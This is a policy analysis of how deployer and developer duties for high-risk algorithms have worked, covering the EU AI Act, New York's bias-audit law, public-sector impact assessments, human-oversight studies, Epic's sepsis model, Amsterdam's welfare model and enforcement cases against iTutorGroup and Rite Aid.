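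The rule for older systems may matter more than any of these. The legislators explain that the exemption applies to a system's type and model. If a vendor lawfully sold one copy before December 2027, a private employer that first leases the same product in 2030 is also exempt, as long as the design has not changed significantly. A vendor that redesigned its model to close a gap between men and women could bring itself and all its customers under the rules, while a rival that left its model alone would stay exempt. This gives vendors a reason not to make such fixes, which was probably not intended.

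### Reasons for the delay, and objections to it

Legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. High-risk systems that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on providers' quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

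This is a good argument for giving providers more time. It is weaker for deployers, although they depend on providers for proper instructions and information about risks. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software scores them, or to name a recruiter who can overrule it. The legislators could have let those duties start on time and postponed the others.

Critics also object to the content of the duties. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for affected people to take part in the assessments. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the process, notes that the Act's preamble suggests involving them. Article 27 doesn't require it. In November 2026 civil society groups urged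 EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is concerned about the "filter" that lets a provider conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. FRA wants authorities to apply the filter narrowly and monitor its use. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) describes the study behind these recommendations, for which FRA interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI in fields including employment, policing and social benefits. The filter is less of a risk for résumé ranking than elsewhere, because the Act always treats a listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk. Providers that use the filter must still register, but the 2026 amendment removed the summary of their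 reasons from the public entry. Outsiders will see that a provider claimed the exemption but will have to ask an authority why.

### What similar assessments have produced

The existing duty most similar to Article 27 is the data protection impact assessment. Since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required one before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The organisation normally keeps the document to itself, and must consult the regulator only if it cannot reduce a high risk. No study appears to have compared harm to individuals between similar organisations with and without these assessments, so the evidence consists of audits and individual cases.

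Some of the best figures on whether organisations assess and register their AI systems come from the Netherlands Court of Audit. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it reported that 70 Dutch government organisations were using, testing or had used 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% were in the public register of government algorithms. These figures don't measure breaches, since some of the systems used no personal data or posed little risk, and registration was not yet compulsory. But these organisations had more reason than most to assess their algorithms voluntarily, because faulty fraud detection in childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

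Even a completed assessment may come too late to prevent harm. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, after the list had already done damage. The fine included €450,000 because the tax administration had waited more than a year to ask its own data protection officer for advice on assessing the risks.

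Regulators and courts can make an organisation redo a poor assessment. In October 2023 Britain's Information Commissioner provisionally found that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, particularly to children. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024. The assessment improved, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether children were safer.

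South Wales Police carried out a data protection impact assessment before using facial recognition to scan crowds for wanted people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the assessment deficient because it had wrongly assumed that the scanning didn't interfere with people's privacy rights. The court also found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to learn whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force and London's Metropolitan Police then commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023 that false matches fell disproportionately on Black people when the match threshold was set low, but found no significant difference at 0.6 or above. A deployer could act on that finding on its own by keeping the threshold high. But the pressure to test came from a lawsuit and a separate duty to consider equality, and the assessment had not included such a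 measurement.

Canada has the most elaborate scheme. Since April 2020, its federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before they put an automated decision system into use. The questionnaire covers risks and the measures taken to reduce them, and the answers determine which of four impact levels applies. A score of up to 25% of the maximum gives Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III and anything higher Level IV. If the department scores at least 80% on the mitigation questions, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. The system can decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

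A department with a raw score of 52% would therefore start at Level III. With enough mitigation, its score would drop to about 44%, which is Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the decision. This is an advantage over Article 27, because the answers affect what the department must do. It also gives a department that scores itself a reason to describe its safeguards generously.

Relatively few of these assessments have been published. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues published a register of nearly 300 uses of AI and automation across the Canadian government. At the time, the official portal held fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the 300 probably fell outside the rules, which cover only systems used in decisions about clients and exclude those from before 2020. Outsiders could not tell which ones, so Canada also had a form of null compliance.

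Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for public bodies to publish a record of each significant tool, explaining what it does, which data it uses and how people oversee it. In February 2024, the government made the records compulsory for central departments through policy, not legislation. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records as of January 2025. In a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023, 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered had already deployed AI. Departments published 14 records in December 2024, weeks after *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a tool since the duty began, so press coverage seems to have prompted them to publish when the policy alone had not.

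The Dutch, Canadian and British figures all concern public bodies, which answer to ministers and auditors and have less reason than companies to hide a poor result. Their low numbers are therefore a bad sign for private deployers. The schemes were also easy to ignore, because none carried the kind of fines that Article 26 allows.

In 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported that Amsterdam had built a model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. The city's tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so it adjusted the training data. In a live pilot, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it did no better than caseworkers at picking the right applications, so the city dropped it. The assessment changed the city's decision because the city chose to measure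 error rates by group, first on old data and again in use, and Article 27 requires neither measurement.

### Whether human overseers catch errors

The human-oversight duty rests on the assumption that a trained person with authority will notice when a system goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and shifts the blame to front-line staff when the tools fail. Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm in advance, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit that justification to public review.

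Part of the evidence came from Green's own experiments with Yiling Chen. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked 554 online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Participants who saw an algorithm's estimate still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They could not judge its accuracy or their own, and its advice raised their estimates more for Black defendants. Critics could object that professionals would do better, since the participants were paid online workers with nothing at stake.

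Newer trials have tested professionals. Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers accepted many of the wrong suggestions.

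*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's research centre, provides the evidence closest to Article 26. The researchers gave 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany hiring and lending decisions to make. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

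Wilson and colleagues (2025) found much the same for race in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Their 528 participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. With no recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, the participants did too, in up to 90% of cases where the bias was severe. If an employer had relied on people like these to correct a biased ranking tool, its choices would still have been biased.

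Overseers can help if they have knowledge that the model lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

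Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate, and for a time the software miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports, from the hotline's records, that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The workers could also see the caller's allegations and the family's file, which gave them independent grounds to doubt the score. The study covers only one workplace, but its subjects were doing their actual jobs, unlike those in most of the experiments.

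If the Dublin employer's overseer sees only names and scores, she has nothing to check the scores against. Reading the résumés takes time. Suppose the tool rejects 790 applicants, 40 of whom deserved an interview. Spending three minutes on each rejected résumé would take her almost 40 hours. A spot check of 50 would contain two or three of the mistakes, and if she recognised only one mistake in five, like the least experienced radiologists, she would find about one mistake in every two checks. She could calculate the selection rates for men and women in a few minutes, which would reveal the gap but not which applicants had suffered from it.

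An employer could also test its overseers by planting 20 résumés with deliberately wrong scores among the real ones and counting how many the overseers caught. If they caught four, the employer would know that its oversight was mostly a formality. Article 26 requires overseers to have "competence" but doesn't require a test like this. The Commission's upcoming guidelines could recommend one, which would cost little and give inspectors better evidence to ask for than a training certificate.

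### Where the EU repeats New York's mistakes

The EU's design avoids several of the weaknesses that left New York's regulator unable to tell who was breaking the law.

| Problem in New York | The EU's rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer decides whether its use of a tool is covered | Coverage follows the system's intended purpose, whatever weight the employer gives the score | Products on the market before December 2027 are mostly exempt |
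| No authority learns who uses a tool | Deployers with an Article 27 duty notify an authority; public authorities also register | Ordinary private employers do neither |
| An employer can ignore a bad result | A deployer must suspend a system that it has reason to think endangers rights | Nothing makes it look for such reasons |
| The city's review missed problems in posted audits | Authorities receive assessments on a standard form | They don't have to check them |
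| The auditor's method could hide a gap | No prescribed audit | Deployers assess themselves and need not publish any figures |

The rule on coverage is the EU law's clearest improvement over New York's. An employer in New York can fall outside the law by giving the tool's score less weight, but one in Dublin would still be covered because the tool would still be software intended for ranking job applicants. An inspector could use a vendor's customer list to find employers to check.

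Notification will help only if someone reads the notifications. If a national authority received 2,000 assessments and had two people who could each review one in half a day, they would need more than two years to finish. Registration by public authorities is more promising because journalists, unions and researchers can do some of the checking without waiting for the national authority. For example, if a newspaper learns that a city ranks welfare claimants with AI and finds no entry in the database, it can ask the city to explain. The British records suggest that this kind of outside scrutiny works.

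The EU's rules for private employers are weaker than New York's on public disclosure. If the public hospital and the retailer lease the same tool, applicants to the hospital will be able to look up a summary of its assessment, while applicants to the retailer will learn little more than that software is involved. In New York, applicants or their lawyers could at least look up the retailer's impact ratios.

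## Whether deployers can find and fix faults in systems they did not build

An employer that wants to check its résumé tool may not be able to do so alone, because a useful check needs five things, and the employer and the vendor each hold some of them.

| What the check needs | What that means for a résumé tool | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Each applicant's score and whether they got an interview | The employer knows who got interviews; the vendor may hold the scores |
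| Demographic data | Applicants' sex, race and, for a fuller check, age or disability | The employer, if it asked and the applicants answered |
| Access to the model | A way to submit test résumés and see the scores | The vendor |
| Skilled staff | Someone who can choose a fair comparison and interpret it | Vendors, auditors and some large employers |
| Power to act | Changing the cut-off, retraining the model or ending the contract | The employer, except that only the vendor can retrain |

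If it knew each applicant's sex and whether they were interviewed, the Manhattan employer could work out that it interviewed 25% of the men and 15% of the women. To learn how much of that gap came from the software, it would need to run test résumés through the model. It could never fully establish which rejections were mistakes, because it does not see how the people it turned away would have done the job.

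Hospitals and banks can more easily test the systems they use, because a hospital eventually learns which patients fell ill and a bank learns which borrowers stopped paying. This may be one reason much of the best evidence of users testing software comes from fields other than hiring.

### What New York's auditors could not get

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists working with Local Law 144 between July 2023 and January 2024. One auditor called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles to clients complying with the NYC law" and said they had to be aggressive to get the data. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors blocked access. Because the law puts no duty on vendors, employers and their auditors have to persuade vendors to help.

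Some clients had never recorded applicants' ethnicity or sex because they considered the information sensitive, and then claimed that their tools could not be biased. Auditors also said that people in the trade still guessed applicants' sex and race from their names, which the city forbids.

One client with no data on sex assumed an even split, because the US population is about half male. If the Manhattan employer did this for both its 1,000 applicants and its 210 interviewees, it would report that 105 of 500 men and 105 of 500 women got interviews. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0 instead of the true 0.6, as it would be for any tool, however biased.

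The city gives little guidance on sampling, and one interviewee said a dishonest auditor who wanted to please a client could also easily pick rows "that would give stellar results".

These accounts come mostly from people who sell audits or related services, and 25 of the 42 people the researchers invited did not take part. Vendors may also have had good reasons to withhold applicants' personal data. Still, the complaints are specific, and they are consistent with the large number of applicants of unknown sex or race in the published audits.

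Some employers take a bad result seriously once they have seen it. One auditor said that clients who had been "frugal" with data gave full access once early results pointed to a problem. Another described clients moving from denial to despair and then acceptance. Neither account shows that anyone repaired a tool.

Auditors disagreed about whether to help employers reduce bias. Some gave advice, while others thought that an auditor who gives advice stops being independent. Independence is valuable, but without advice, an employer with no analysts of its own may receive a table of ratios and then have to hire a second firm to tell it what to do.

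### What different kinds of access can establish

The kind of access limits what even a well-staffed auditor can conclude. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor that chooses the inputs can attribute the results to the system itself, while other kinds of access give less conclusive evidence.

Suppose an auditor takes 500 real résumés, changes only the applicant's sex and finds that the women's versions score four points lower on average. The model is then lowering scores because of sex or something that signals it. The auditor would still need the employer's records to learn how many interviews women lost as a result, because that depends on the cut-off score.

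Submitting test résumés also weakens the trade-secret objection, since the auditor never sees the code or the training data. The employer could run the same test before signing a contract and after each update. But Cen and Alur accept that such a test cannot show whether the developer followed good practice, and that it cannot give rejected applicants everything they might need for a legal claim.

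### The sepsis alert

The best-documented case of users finding a fault in software they bought involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, which sells electronic health-record software, released the model in 2018. It scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's "area under the curve" was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. The model missed two thirds of the cases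 and raised frequent false alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The two sides had counted sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that defining sepsis by billing codes was too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. An employer could face the same problem if a vendor tested its tool against past managers' ratings and the employer cared about something else.

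Timing was a second weakness. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that Michigan researchers later examined the scores of 77,000 hospitalised adults. They found that the model looked accurate when they counted predictions made after patients had already received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time doctors already suspected it. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's prescription could raise the score.

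Other hospitals got different results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a test at nine hospitals, the model did worse where patients were sicker. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays. It put the model's average performance at 0.65 and attributed nearly all the variation to real differences between sites.

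A mediocre model can still help if a hospital uses it well. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which Epic's alert led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without increasing harmful treatment. MetroHealth sent the alerts to emergency-department pharmacists as well as clinicians.

### What Epic and the hospitals changed

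In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis and let each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. Epic says it began this work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study did not start the redesign, though it may have influenced it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. They found no sign that it worked unusually badly for patients of a particular age, sex or race, but they did not measure whether it saved lives.

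The new model still needed local settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Even with the right settings, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered alerts did not develop sepsis. No single cut-off would have been correct for all the vendor's customers, which supports the case for making users test.

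Finding the fault did not lead to a quick fix. All four systems used the original model for live alerts until they installed its replacement, and Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024. Michigan was therefore still using the original model for alerts more than three years after its own researchers had published the model's failings. By August 2025, 95 organisations had adopted the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

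The hospitals may have judged a poor alert better than none. Wong and colleagues say they could not run both models silently for a comparison because the sites depended on the alerts for patient care. An employer can go back to reading résumés more easily than a hospital can give up alerts its staff rely on, though this may not be true of a retailer with 50,000 applicants.

No legal duty on deployers appears to have prompted the Michigan test. The researchers had patient records, medical knowledge and an academic reason to publish an unfavorable result. Few hospitals and hardly any employers have all three.

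### How many hospitals test

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports a 2024 survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI through their health-record software. Of those hospitals, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, using data from their own hospital or group. Smaller shares had tested all or most of their models.

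| Hospitals testing all or most of their models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals using predictive AI | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Member of a multi-hospital group | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |

Whether a hospital tests its AI systems for accuracy depends much more on belonging to a group than on size. In 2024, the share of hospitals that tested was 9 percentage points higher among large hospitals than small ones, and 35 points higher among group members than independent hospitals. A small hospital in a group can probably use the group's analysts and committees. The gap between group members and independent hospitals widened in one year because group members tested more and independent hospitals did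 not.

These figures may make hospitals' testing look better than it is, because hospitals reported on their own practice, only about half of those contacted responded, and a "test" could be anything from a thorough study to a glance at the vendor's dashboard. Another 15% didn't know how many of their models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know how many had been tested for bias. The survey did not cover whether hospitals changed or dropped models after testing them.

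An earlier study by Nong and colleagues, using the 2023 survey, found that hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were also more likely to test. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers warned of a "growing digital divide" between rich and poor hospitals. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the reasons they suggested for not testing included cost, a lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it.

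### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built its Smart Check welfare model itself, so it had all five things in the first table. Its experience is therefore a better guide to what a determined deployer can do with full control than to what an employer can do with a leased tool.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city trained a model on past investigations and tried it on welfare applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The model scored each application on 15 pieces of information, and any application above 0.56 went to an investigator. Investigators checked the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants, which gave the city a record of the model's mistakes.

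Which group the model was biased against depended on the measure. According to the city's figures for the original version, of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch citizenship, the model flagged about 530, of whom 177 had done nothing that warranted investigation. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 346, of whom 137 were wrongly flagged. A non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. But among the people flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch were wrongly flagged, so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch people.

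The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that it wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports notes that when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another. A law that required a bias test without naming the measure would let a deployer publish whichever figure looked better.

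To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case carried in training. This removed most of the gap by nationality, but full-time parents fared worse than before. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed its analysis of bias among the advantages of the new approach.

In the live pilot, which covered all incoming applications from June to August 2023, the bias by nationality reversed, and the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find something. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, because over half the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

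This system would have passed a test before its first use. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and it ended the whole project in autumn 2024.

European data protection law applied to Amsterdam throughout its project, but the same law did not make other public bodies test for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam chose to test, and spent hundreds of thousands of euros on the project over several years, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Officials abandoned it because of both the results and political pressure.

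### Banks and the models they buy

US bank supervisors have long expected lenders to check the models they use, including those they buy. Banks and their service providers relied heavily on guidance from 2011, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies withdrew that guidance and issued a shorter replacement. They also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

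The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle that a bank should validate a vendor's model, either itself or through an outside party. Validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and where it is unreliable. The bank should understand the model's design and development data, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to validate the model.

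The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. New York's law requires nothing similar of employers.

Compliance is now voluntary. The agencies say a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. A large bank should still validate a conventional credit-scoring model, but the guidance doesn't cover a chatbot that helps loan officers assess applications.

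Banks have their own financial reason to keep checking the models they use. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 to each of 10,000 people because a model predicts that 2% will default, and 5% do. The 300 extra defaults could cost the bank $3 million, and it will know within a few years. An employer whose software wrongly rejects 40 women sees no such loss in its accounts.

But a bank that validates a model to protect its own money can still miss unfairness to applicants. It never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it may not notice that a model scores one group too harshly. The guidance defines model risk in terms of financial consequences and does not ask banks to compare groups. Banks also seldom publish their validation work, so outsiders can't count how many bought models they have repaired or refused. Whether large banks keep validating models under the weaker text would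 be good evidence of how far self-interest motivates them without a firm rule.

### Lack of capacity or lack of will

Small deployers would struggle to test for bias even with willing staff. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 admissions a year and 80 cases of sepsis, of which its model catches 48. The true catch rate could plausibly be between 49% and 70%. If ten of the 80 patients are Black and the model catches six of them, the range for Black patients is about 31% to 83%, so the hospital could detect only a very large gap between them and other patients. A hospital group with 4,000 cases could estimate its overall rate to within two percentage points. Pooling data would help the small hospital, although a pooled figure can hide a problem at one site.

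Lack of capacity explains the hospital figures better than bad faith does. A hospital gains nothing from an alert that misses sick patients, and independent hospitals don't obviously have more to hide than members of a group, yet they test far less. If the law required them to test and they got no help, many would probably file the vendor's report as their own, and others might stop using the software. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of group members.

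Very few New York employers had posted a bias audit, although the audit is simple arithmetic once the data are available and a Fortune 500 company can afford one. Vendors' refusals may be why some posted nothing, but the employers that gave a reason mostly said the law did not cover them, and those that paid for an audit and then withheld it clearly had the capacity.

Some hospitals may fail to test out of indifference, rather than incapacity or bad faith, because nobody pays them to or because they think the law doesn't require it. A legal duty to test could change both, but it could not supply an analyst to a hospital that lacks one. This suggests asking less of small deployers than of large ones. A shop with six vacancies could keep records of its scores, cut-offs and interview decisions and give them to whoever tests the tool, while a national retailer should do the testing itself.

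### What contracts and documents can supply

Several of the auditors' difficulties come from contracts, and better contracts could remove them. An employer could require the vendor to share every applicant's score, accept test résumés from the employer's auditor, and give notice of updates before they take effect. It could also strike out any confidentiality clause that blocks an audit. Large buyers can probably get such terms, but small employers usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract, so a legislature that wants them to check their tools would have to make the terms compulsory.

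Documentation is easier to require. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule required developers of certified health software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools. But hospitals could have known the accuracy range Epic reported for its sepsis model and still been misled, because the figures used a different definition of sepsis and came from other hospitals. A useful document would state how the developer defined success, whom it tested the tool on and which cut-offs it tried, so that a customer could spot a mismatch before buying.

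Vendors may also make testing easier. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using the market-leading record system tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of hospitals using other systems. Built-in testing tools could explain part of the gap, though the market leader's customers may also be richer.

Amsterdam allowed outside scrutiny without releasing personal data. Lighthouse Reports sent its analysis code to the city, which ran it on the real records and returned only totals. A vendor could do the same for an employer's auditor. The auditor would have to trust the vendor to run the code honestly, though a regulator could make cheating riskier by occasionally repeating the analysis on site. Reproducing results may also be difficult, since Amsterdam cooperated fully but could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

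No vendor can supply demographic details that the employer never collected. Auditors can partly work around this gap with software that groups similar people and looks for groups that fare badly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used such a tool on a system run by DUO, the Dutch education agency. Someone still has to work out who the people in a badly treated group are. It is simpler for an employer to ask applicants for their demographic details and explain why, though some will decline to answer.

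One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees proposed that vendors publish the audits of every employer using their tools. A small employer with too few applicants for a meaningful audit could then see how the same software had performed for similar firms. Settling in advance who repairs a fault would also help. If the contract required the vendor to retrain the model or refund the fee whenever an independent test found a gap above an agreed size, the employer would have a financial reason to run the test.

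## How developer duties and lawsuits over harm have worked

Only a vendor can retrain its model, so a law that binds vendors should avoid some of the obstacles that employers and their auditors met in New York. Lawsuits may avoid others, because a court can order a firm to hand over records that an auditor can only request. Both approaches still depend on the same five steps as deployer duties, which begin with recognizing that the law applies and end with a change that reduces harm. The most relevant evidence is one round of British audits, two finished cases against companies that used software, and three suits against vendors, only one of which has ended.

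### Britain's audits of recruitment vendors

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited developers and suppliers of AI tools that find, screen or select job candidates. The companies took part voluntarily. Auditors read their policies and design documents, interviewed technical and privacy staff, and examined ten areas, including bias testing, human review and contracts with recruiters. They did not examine generative AI or emotion detection in video interviews.

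The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations. The companies accepted all of them, 97% in full and 3% in part.

Some of the faults could have affected who got a job. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with particular protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, which the ICO considers too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Such guesses work, at best, for broad categories such as "Asian", so a vendor relying on them could not detect a gap that affected a smaller group. One vendor had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, reasoning that it was "at least better than random", although the tool gave only indicative grades and recruiters could correct them. Other recommendations concerned privacy notices, retention periods and contracts, so the total of 296 includes changes to documents as well as software.

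The vendors the ICO audited usually tested for bias, often with the four-fifths rule, and could generally show what they had changed after finding a problem, such as giving less weight to a data point that disadvantaged a group. New York's audits have left no evidence of such changes. But vendors that volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than the rest, and these vendors had made their changes before the ICO arrived.

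The audits also support the argument that regulators can intervene efficiently through vendors. Most vendors trained a single model centrally and supplied it to every recruiter in the same way. Several had wrongly classed themselves as "processors", firms that only follow a customer's instructions about personal data, and some had tried to pass all responsibility to recruiters through vague contracts. A regulator can correct these problems once per vendor instead of once per employer.

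It is less clear how many recommendations the vendors carried out. When it announced the results, the ICO (2024) said it had followed up and confirmed that they had implemented its recommended actions. In the full report, it said only that it had followed up with certain companies that still had significant risks, and confirmed that they had done work "towards implementing" the recommendations. In June 2025 the ICO said it would next look at how employers and recruitment platforms use automated decisions. There do not appear to be public figures on whether the audited tools now treat groups of candidates more equally.

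### The EU's duties on providers

The AI Act will require some of what those vendors did voluntarily. A provider of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks throughout its life, examine its training and test data for bias, document the design, and build in logging and a way for people to intervene. The instructions must tell deployers how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Before selling a hiring tool, the provider must check that it meets the requirements, declare that it does and register it. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the tool and correct, withdraw or disable it if it doesn't comply.

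On paper, these duties are stronger than the deployers' duties because the provider has to look for bias and act on it. But providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, without an outside body. A vendor could test its tool at one cut-off and declare in good faith that it complies, even though some customers use a different cut-off. Monitoring after the sale could catch the mismatch, but only if those customers send back their results.

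Legislators postponed these duties along with the deployers', and the same exemption covers older products, so their effect is just as untested.

### Two cases against companies that used software

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job-discrimination law, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup in May 2022. The EEOC alleged that the company's application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified Americans in 2020. One applicant had noticed the problem after submitting two applications that were identical except for the date of birth and getting an interview only with the more recent date.

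iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in August 2023 for $365,000, or roughly $1,800 for each rejected applicant. It also agreed to adopt anti-discrimination policies and training. By then it had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the settlement compensated people for the past but had few, if any, new applicants to protect.

The software applied a fixed rule, not a learned model, and the EEOC alleged deliberate discrimination. Local Law 144 probably would not have covered the case, because it addresses neither age bias nor rules that people set by hand.

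The second case involved the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers as a result. One person's photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group.

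The FTC faulted Rite Aid for failing to test the system's accuracy, control the quality of its images or train staff properly. It did not have to prove that the company meant to treat anyone unfairly. The FTC punished Rite Aid after the harm for skipping much of what a deployer duty would have required beforehand.

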